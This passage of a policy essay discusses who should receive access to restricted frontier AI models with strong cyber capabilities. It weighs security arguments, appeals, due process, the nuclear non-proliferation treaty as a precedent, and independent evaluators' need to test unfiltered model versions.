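These cases suggest two questions about an applicant for a frontier model. The first is whether the applicant would have a claim if the model were safe. Someone who wants the unfiltered version out of curiosity would not, so there is no claim to weigh against the danger. The second is whether there is a safe way to meet a claim that does exist. A hospital that needs protection is like the quarry if the developer can check it. If the developer can't, the hospital is like the Brazilian researcher, and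 a cybersecurity agency with access could examine its systems, as one of the two laboratories could run the researcher's experiment.

The hospital's patients are third parties too. When the hospital asks for Mythos to protect them, the choice is between their safety and that of the people a leak would endanger, so the developer can't settle the matter just by appealing to safety. It can argue that supplying a tool that somebody then uses against strangers is worse than failing to protect a hospital from criminals unconnected to the developer. Many people would agree, but that gives the danger of a leak more weight without eliminating the patients' claim.

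### The levels of access it affects

The security argument hardly affects the claim to a share of the benefits, because software fixes, free scans, medicines and money don't let anyone break into a network. A developer may have to time its disclosures carefully, since attackers study fixes, but that is a reason to help people install updates quickly, not to withhold them.

The security argument for restricting the safeguarded version succeeds only while its filters don't work, as Anthropic thought was the case in the spring of 2026. Once they work, the argument justifies limits on suspicious accounts and bulk copying, but not refusing access to a student, a lawyer or a clinic that runs its appointments on Fable, whatever their nationality.

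The security case for restricting access is much stronger for the less restricted version of a model. A developer may reasonably refuse applicants it can't check, as well as checked applicants that can't protect their own accounts. But security doesn't justify refusing an applicant that passes the same tests as the organisations that already have access, so Anthropic would need another reason to do so, such as a shortage of chips.

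The security case is strongest against handing over the weights of a model more capable than any published model, because even the most trustworthy recipient could have them stolen and no one can take them back. The case weakens as published models catch up. Once anyone can download a model that matches Mythos Preview in every dangerous capability, security will no longer be a reason for Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview's weights.

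## What is owed to those refused access

Suppose Anthropic is right to refuse the German hospital the less restricted version of Mythos, because the hospital's staff share passwords and a thief could easily get into its account. The danger to the thief's victims outweighs the hospital's claim, but the hospital's patients are still at risk and the claim still has some moral weight. To respect it, Anthropic should publish its criteria beforehand, give reasons for the refusal, allow an appeal, limit how long the refusal lasts, and offer a substitute.

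A government that refuses access owes the same five things. Someone who wants an unfiltered model out of curiosity has no claim and is owed only a clear no. Attackers can also read the criteria and file appeals, so each of the five obligations has a drawback.

### Criteria and reasons

A hospital that knows the criteria for access can meet them before it applies. Published criteria also let outsiders notice when a well-connected firm gets access without meeting them.

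Some criteria work just as well when attackers know them. OpenAI told individual members of Daybreak, its trusted access programme, to set up a physical security key by 1 September 2026. The key protects an account even if thieves know about the requirement. But a rule that flags applications from certain internet addresses stops working once criminals learn which ones. A developer can therefore publish what it asks of applicants and keep secret how it detects dishonest ones. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's checks to banks' checks on their customers. Banks tell people which documents to bring, but not which transfers trigger an alert.

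Giving reasons for a refusal lets an applicant, such as a hospital, correct a mistake or fix a fault. The reasons also show whether the developer thinks the hospital is dangerous, has no spare chips, or just prefers other customers. But a criminal who learns that his phone number matched a banned account will buy a new phone. The developer could name only the kind of problem, such as identity, security, intended use or capacity, which would show the hospital where to look without helping the criminal much.

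An independent reviewer could see any reasons withheld from the person refused access. In some British deportation cases, lawyers with security clearance see the secret evidence and argue for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Once they have seen it, they usually can't discuss it with that person, so they can't ask whether there is an innocent explanation. Whoever refuses access should therefore keep as little secret as possible.

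### Appeals

Most of the applicants that a good check refuses may be honest. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations apply and 20 of them are fronts for criminals. The check catches 18 of the fronts and wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 honest organisations, which is 49. It decides about 95% of the applications correctly, yet nearly three quarters of those it refuses are honest. In the same example, an appeal would admit 40 of the 49 honest organisations, but also one of the 18 fronts.

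| | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Honest organisations refused | 49 | 9 |
| Criminal fronts admitted | 2 | 3 |

Suppose appeals give access to 40 honest organisations and one front. If each honest organisation would use the model to prevent an expected $50,000 of harm and the front would do $1 million, appeals prevent $2 million of harm and cause $1 million. If the front would do $3 million, appeals cause more harm than they prevent. The case for a full appeal is therefore good where the developer can limit the harm by closing an account quickly, and weaker for help with dangerous biology. Even there, an applicant should be able to correct a plain mistake, such as being confused with another clinic of the same name.

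Criminals could use repeated appeals to find out what works. Limiting applicants to one appeal per refusal, and having the reviewer check their identity, would prevent most of that. The reviewer must not be the person who refused access.

### Time limits and substitutes

A restriction with no end date tends to last because nobody has to defend it. If it lapses after three months unless whoever imposed it produces fresh evidence, the work of justifying it falls on the party that wants to keep it. A review date gives attackers almost no help in breaking into a network. Approvals should expire too, so that a hospital that has let its security slip has to qualify again.

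The length of a delay also needs a reason. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of up to 30 days before the strongest models are released to the public. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a security review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable".

The right substitute for access depends on the claim. A student can use the safeguarded version. The nurse who corrected Wikipedia articles has a claim to a share of the benefits, and free security scans wouldn't satisfy it. Anthropic lets anyone use its ordinary models to find flaws in their own source code, which is a good substitute for a software firm. This helps the hospital much less, because it runs software that other companies wrote and doesn't have the source code. The hospital needs somebody with the stronger model to examine its systems, or at least to find and fix the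 flaws in the products it buys. Attackers would learn little from such help beyond what they can learn from the fixes.

The conditions apply only where the developer is overriding a claim the applicant has, which limits what they require of a private company. A shop needn't explain why it won't serve someone, but few people have a claim of that kind on a shop.

### How the developers' programmes work

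As of December 2026, Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, but individuals cannot ordinarily get Red. Blue leaves the standard filters in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, so an independent researcher usually can't get fewer refusals from it.

OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use, and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours a large security company over a rural hospital. It may be a fair way to ration scarce computing power, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives this factor. A hospital that is refused access therefore can't tell whether OpenAI considers it dangerous or thinks it would contribute too little to cybersecurity.

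In August 2026 the programme failed two of the five conditions outright. According to OpenAI's help page, identity checks allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff couldn't explain or change a result. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its checks that month and removed Blue access from the affected individuals. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without promising to restore their access. Some may never have qualified, but any who had were left to prove it again because of OpenAI's mistake.

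In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being refused access after applying as an individual. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI's system still reported that either it couldn't verify the researcher or the account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one person's account, and either company could have been right, but nobody could find out which without a reason for the refusal or a way to appeal it.

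Anthropic's scheme looks somewhat better. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic aims to email applicants either a decision or a request for more information, which would give them a chance to supply missing details. But only paying customers can apply, so a volunteer who maintains free software has to buy a subscription first.

### The American government's role

The US government's criteria are harder to assess because it has not published them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework for carrying out the June order covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Various officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public can't see the thresholds or the list of "trusted partners" who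 get early access. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said partner status may be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities, and publishing them would show hostile states which skills worry American officials most. But attackers would learn nothing useful from knowing which office decides on access, who may apply or how to appeal.

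In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part, and what appeal developers would have (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A hospital that the government keeps off a partner list needs a way to appeal as much as a developer does.

The White House calls the system voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both dispute this, although the two think tanks have different politics. The Center points out that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks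 later. A government request is harder to refuse after a competitor has lost its product. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The June order was also hard to judge because the government didn't explain it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Officials may have had evidence he hadn't seen, but outsiders had no way to check.

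The restrictions ended within weeks, and the June order left Anthropic's older models available as substitutes. But no published rule required either, so the next restriction could last a year.

Since then the government has also turned to how companies supervise themselves. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they must next hire outside auditors by 31 December. Audits may make the models safer, but they don't give refused applicants a way to complain.

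### Who should decide

A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else, and it can answer an application in minutes and close a suspicious account at once. But it also gains by admitting firms that spend a lot and keeping out competitors, and it can call either choice a security decision.

Governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and elections give them an authority that no company has. But the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Neither article shows that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to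 detect.

Courts and independent bodies have less to gain from a decision, but they can be slow. Mark and Scher (2025) calculate in *Governing AI R&D* that an American agency can need up to 208 days to clear one new request for information under federal paperwork rules. By then a published model might be close to matching the restricted one. A judge, however, can issue a temporary order within days, and doesn't have to understand an exploit to see that whoever refused access ignored their own criteria.

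A legislature could set the criteria, the developer could apply them, and an independent reviewer could decide appeals by a fixed deadline. If the hospital applied on 1 March, it might be refused on the 4th and told that shared passwords were the problem. It could set up separate accounts, appeal on the 10th, and have an answer by the 24th. Under OpenAI's August rules, the process would have ended with the refusal on the 4th. A government would still need the power to stop a release in an emergency, but its order should lapse unless a court extends it.

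### What American law would require

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher examine what this would mean if the government licensed AI developers. Due process normally includes notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much of it someone must get, American courts weigh three things, which come from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

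1. how important the person's interest is;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much a better one would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the better procedure.

These rules apply only to people who already have something to lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university didn't renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave him no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to neither a reason nor a hearing, because his contract promised him nothing after the first year. By that reasoning, a hospital whose approved access was cut off by the government would have a better case than one that was still applying. The moral claim goes further than the legal one, which is weakest for the applicants who most need reasons.

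*Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they paid a deposit to cover possible damages. The US Supreme Court held that the state must first give a driver a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault. Mark and Scher think an AI company might likewise be entitled to a hearing before it lost a licence. They expect courts to make an exception for imminent danger, as they did in a 1908 case in which Chicago officials seized spoiled food. The food's owner could still go to court afterwards, and a developer or user who loses access in an emergency should be able to do so too.

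Restrictions on releasing a model may also count as limits on speech before it happens. If so, they would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. These requirements are close to the first three conditions. Mark and Scher also conclude that no agency has the authority to run such a scheme, so Congress would have to create it. They would exempt the scheme from the usual public consultation on new rules because models change so fast, but this would remove one of the few chances for a refused hospital or a small firm to object to the criteria.

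The Constitution limits the government, not private companies, so due process wouldn't apply if Anthropic refused the hospital on its own initiative. It might apply if Anthropic refused on the government's instructions. The Supreme Court also said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. The German hospital would therefore have no due process protection, however the government treated it.

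### Refusal by nationality

A government could publish a ban on all foreigners, explain it, let people appeal against mistakes about their passports, and review it every three months. The ban would still be unjust if nationality were a poor guide to danger, because a fair procedure can't justify a criterion that has little to do with the reason for refusing. People also can't do anything about their nationality, whereas the hospital can change its passwords.

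A state has better grounds for refusing an institution than a whole nationality. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was worried that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse American models. That worry is a reason to refuse those agencies and the firms that act for them, and to check applicants from those countries more carefully. It is a very weak reason to refuse a hospital in Munich, and an even weaker one to refuse a German engineer in San Francisco who already works on the model.

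Some foreign applicants are states. Giving Germany's cybersecurity agency access might protect the country's hospitals and power grid, but Germany would still depend on the US government's goodwill unless that government guaranteed not to cut off access without notice, reasons and a hearing before a neutral party.

### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for such a guarantee is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognised five states as nuclear powers, and all its other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits all members to help exchange equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits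 all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

The right covers only peaceful use, and states disagree about what it includes. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it further for bombs. Iran has long argued that article IV covers enrichment. The United States has denied this, and the treaty doesn't mention enrichment.

The states that sell nuclear technology narrowed the right without amending the treaty. In 1974 India, which had never joined, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The suppliers then formed a group, and in 1978 they published guidelines that urged restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Many developing countries complained that the sellers were rewriting a bargain the buyers had also agreed to. The complaint grew stronger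 in 2008, when the group exempted India from one of its main conditions. This let India, still outside the treaty, obtain nuclear trade that the treaty's members had to earn by giving up weapons.

Supplier states could offer a similar bargain over AI. A state that let inspectors check how it used the less restricted version, and kept the model away from attackers, would get a reliable supply of the model's answers. A claim to the weights would be more like a claim to an enrichment plant, which suppliers have good reason to refuse. States without such a plant can still turn to the IAEA, which keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that can't buy any because of exceptional circumstances. Several countries could likewise keep a reserve of computing capacity and a model to run on it.

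The comparison fails in some important ways:

- Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. A copy of a model's weights leaves nothing missing.
- Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% of the kind of uranium that bombs need, while weapons use about 90%. There is no such gap between using a model to find a flaw in order to fix it and using it to find a flaw in order to exploit it.
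- Governments signed the treaty, but private companies own most frontier models, and no state has agreed to accept inspections in return for using them.
- The nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate over their own weapons. Neither the United States nor China has promised to limit its use of AI in exchange for other states' restraint.

The treaty therefore shows that suppliers have offered something in return when they asked others to go without a dangerous technology, though it doesn't show that Germany has a right to Mythos. It also shows that such an arrangement loses support when suppliers change the terms without the others' agreement, and that a right with vague limits can lead to decades of argument about what it covers.

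### Europe, the G7 and China

RUSI contrasts the American government's secret threshold with the published rules of the EU's AI Act, which let European officials examine models but don't guarantee that Europe can use them. European governments have responded mainly by trying to depend less on American developers. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes support for open-source AI and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems plans to build a national frontier model.

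G7 leaders met in Evian, France, five days after the June order. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes a dispute over who may use the most powerful systems and whether governments can switch them off. RUSI reports that the European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies there, but that they didn't discuss the order and the meeting was inconclusive. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework.

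Companies can offer some reassurance too. RUSI recalls that Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A similar promise would have been of some value to Anthropic's European customers in June, although a company can't guarantee that it would win in court.

China's position matters because many of the published models that other countries fall back on are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. In July The Straits Times reported that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them inside the country.

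The proposal the ministry published on 16 October was milder, according to AsiaOne. It would control the deployment of some models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, and it would exempt technology that is already public.

For now, a country that Washington cuts off can still turn to Chinese models. The five senators warned that unpredictable American restrictions would push governments and businesses towards those models, which gives the United States a selfish reason to treat foreigners fairly. If China also closed its best models, that reason would weaken, but the foreigners' moral claim would grow stronger because they would have lost their substitute.

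### Researchers and auditors

Outside evaluators have a different kind of claim because they test models on behalf of everyone, including people who have never used AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should be able to rely on verifiable evidence about AI and not just on faith in institutions.

This affects what a developer must provide. An evaluator who tests only the filtered version learns whether the filters work that day, but not what a thief could do with the model after removing them. The EU's Code of Practice lists the version with the fewest safeguards among the things that evaluation teams may need, but leaves developers a lot of room to decide what is adequate. METR, an independent evaluator, has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters before release. OpenAI chose to allow this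 and could refuse next time. RUSI thinks that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office more access because the office is also a regulator.

The usual reasons for refusing access are weak when applied to evaluators. An evaluator can work on the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave them. Lack of capacity is rarely a good reason, since AISI's quickest successful attack on its hardest test network used only about $50 of computing power. A developer may still reject an evaluator who can't keep a secret. It may also ask her to delay publishing details that would help attackers until it has fixed the problem, as software companies ask of people who find flaws. But it shouldn't be able to stop her from publishing that a problem exists.

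Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they check. The companies that signed the September accord will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the usual remedies there are public standards and a body that inspects the auditors. For the most dangerous models, a public body could choose the evaluator and charge the developer for the work.

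A safety researcher who wants a frontier model to speed up her own work has a weaker claim than one who wants to test the model. Her research may help everybody, but so may a cancer researcher's, and both need chips that a hospital could use. There may also be no programme that suits her, since the existing ones are for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Developers could easily add a category for her field, and she should then have to meet the same security criteria as other applicants.

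A developer that refuses an evaluator access should publicly announce the refusal, explain why, and say who else will do the test. Giving the reasons to her alone isn't enough, because her claim rests on the public's interest in the test.
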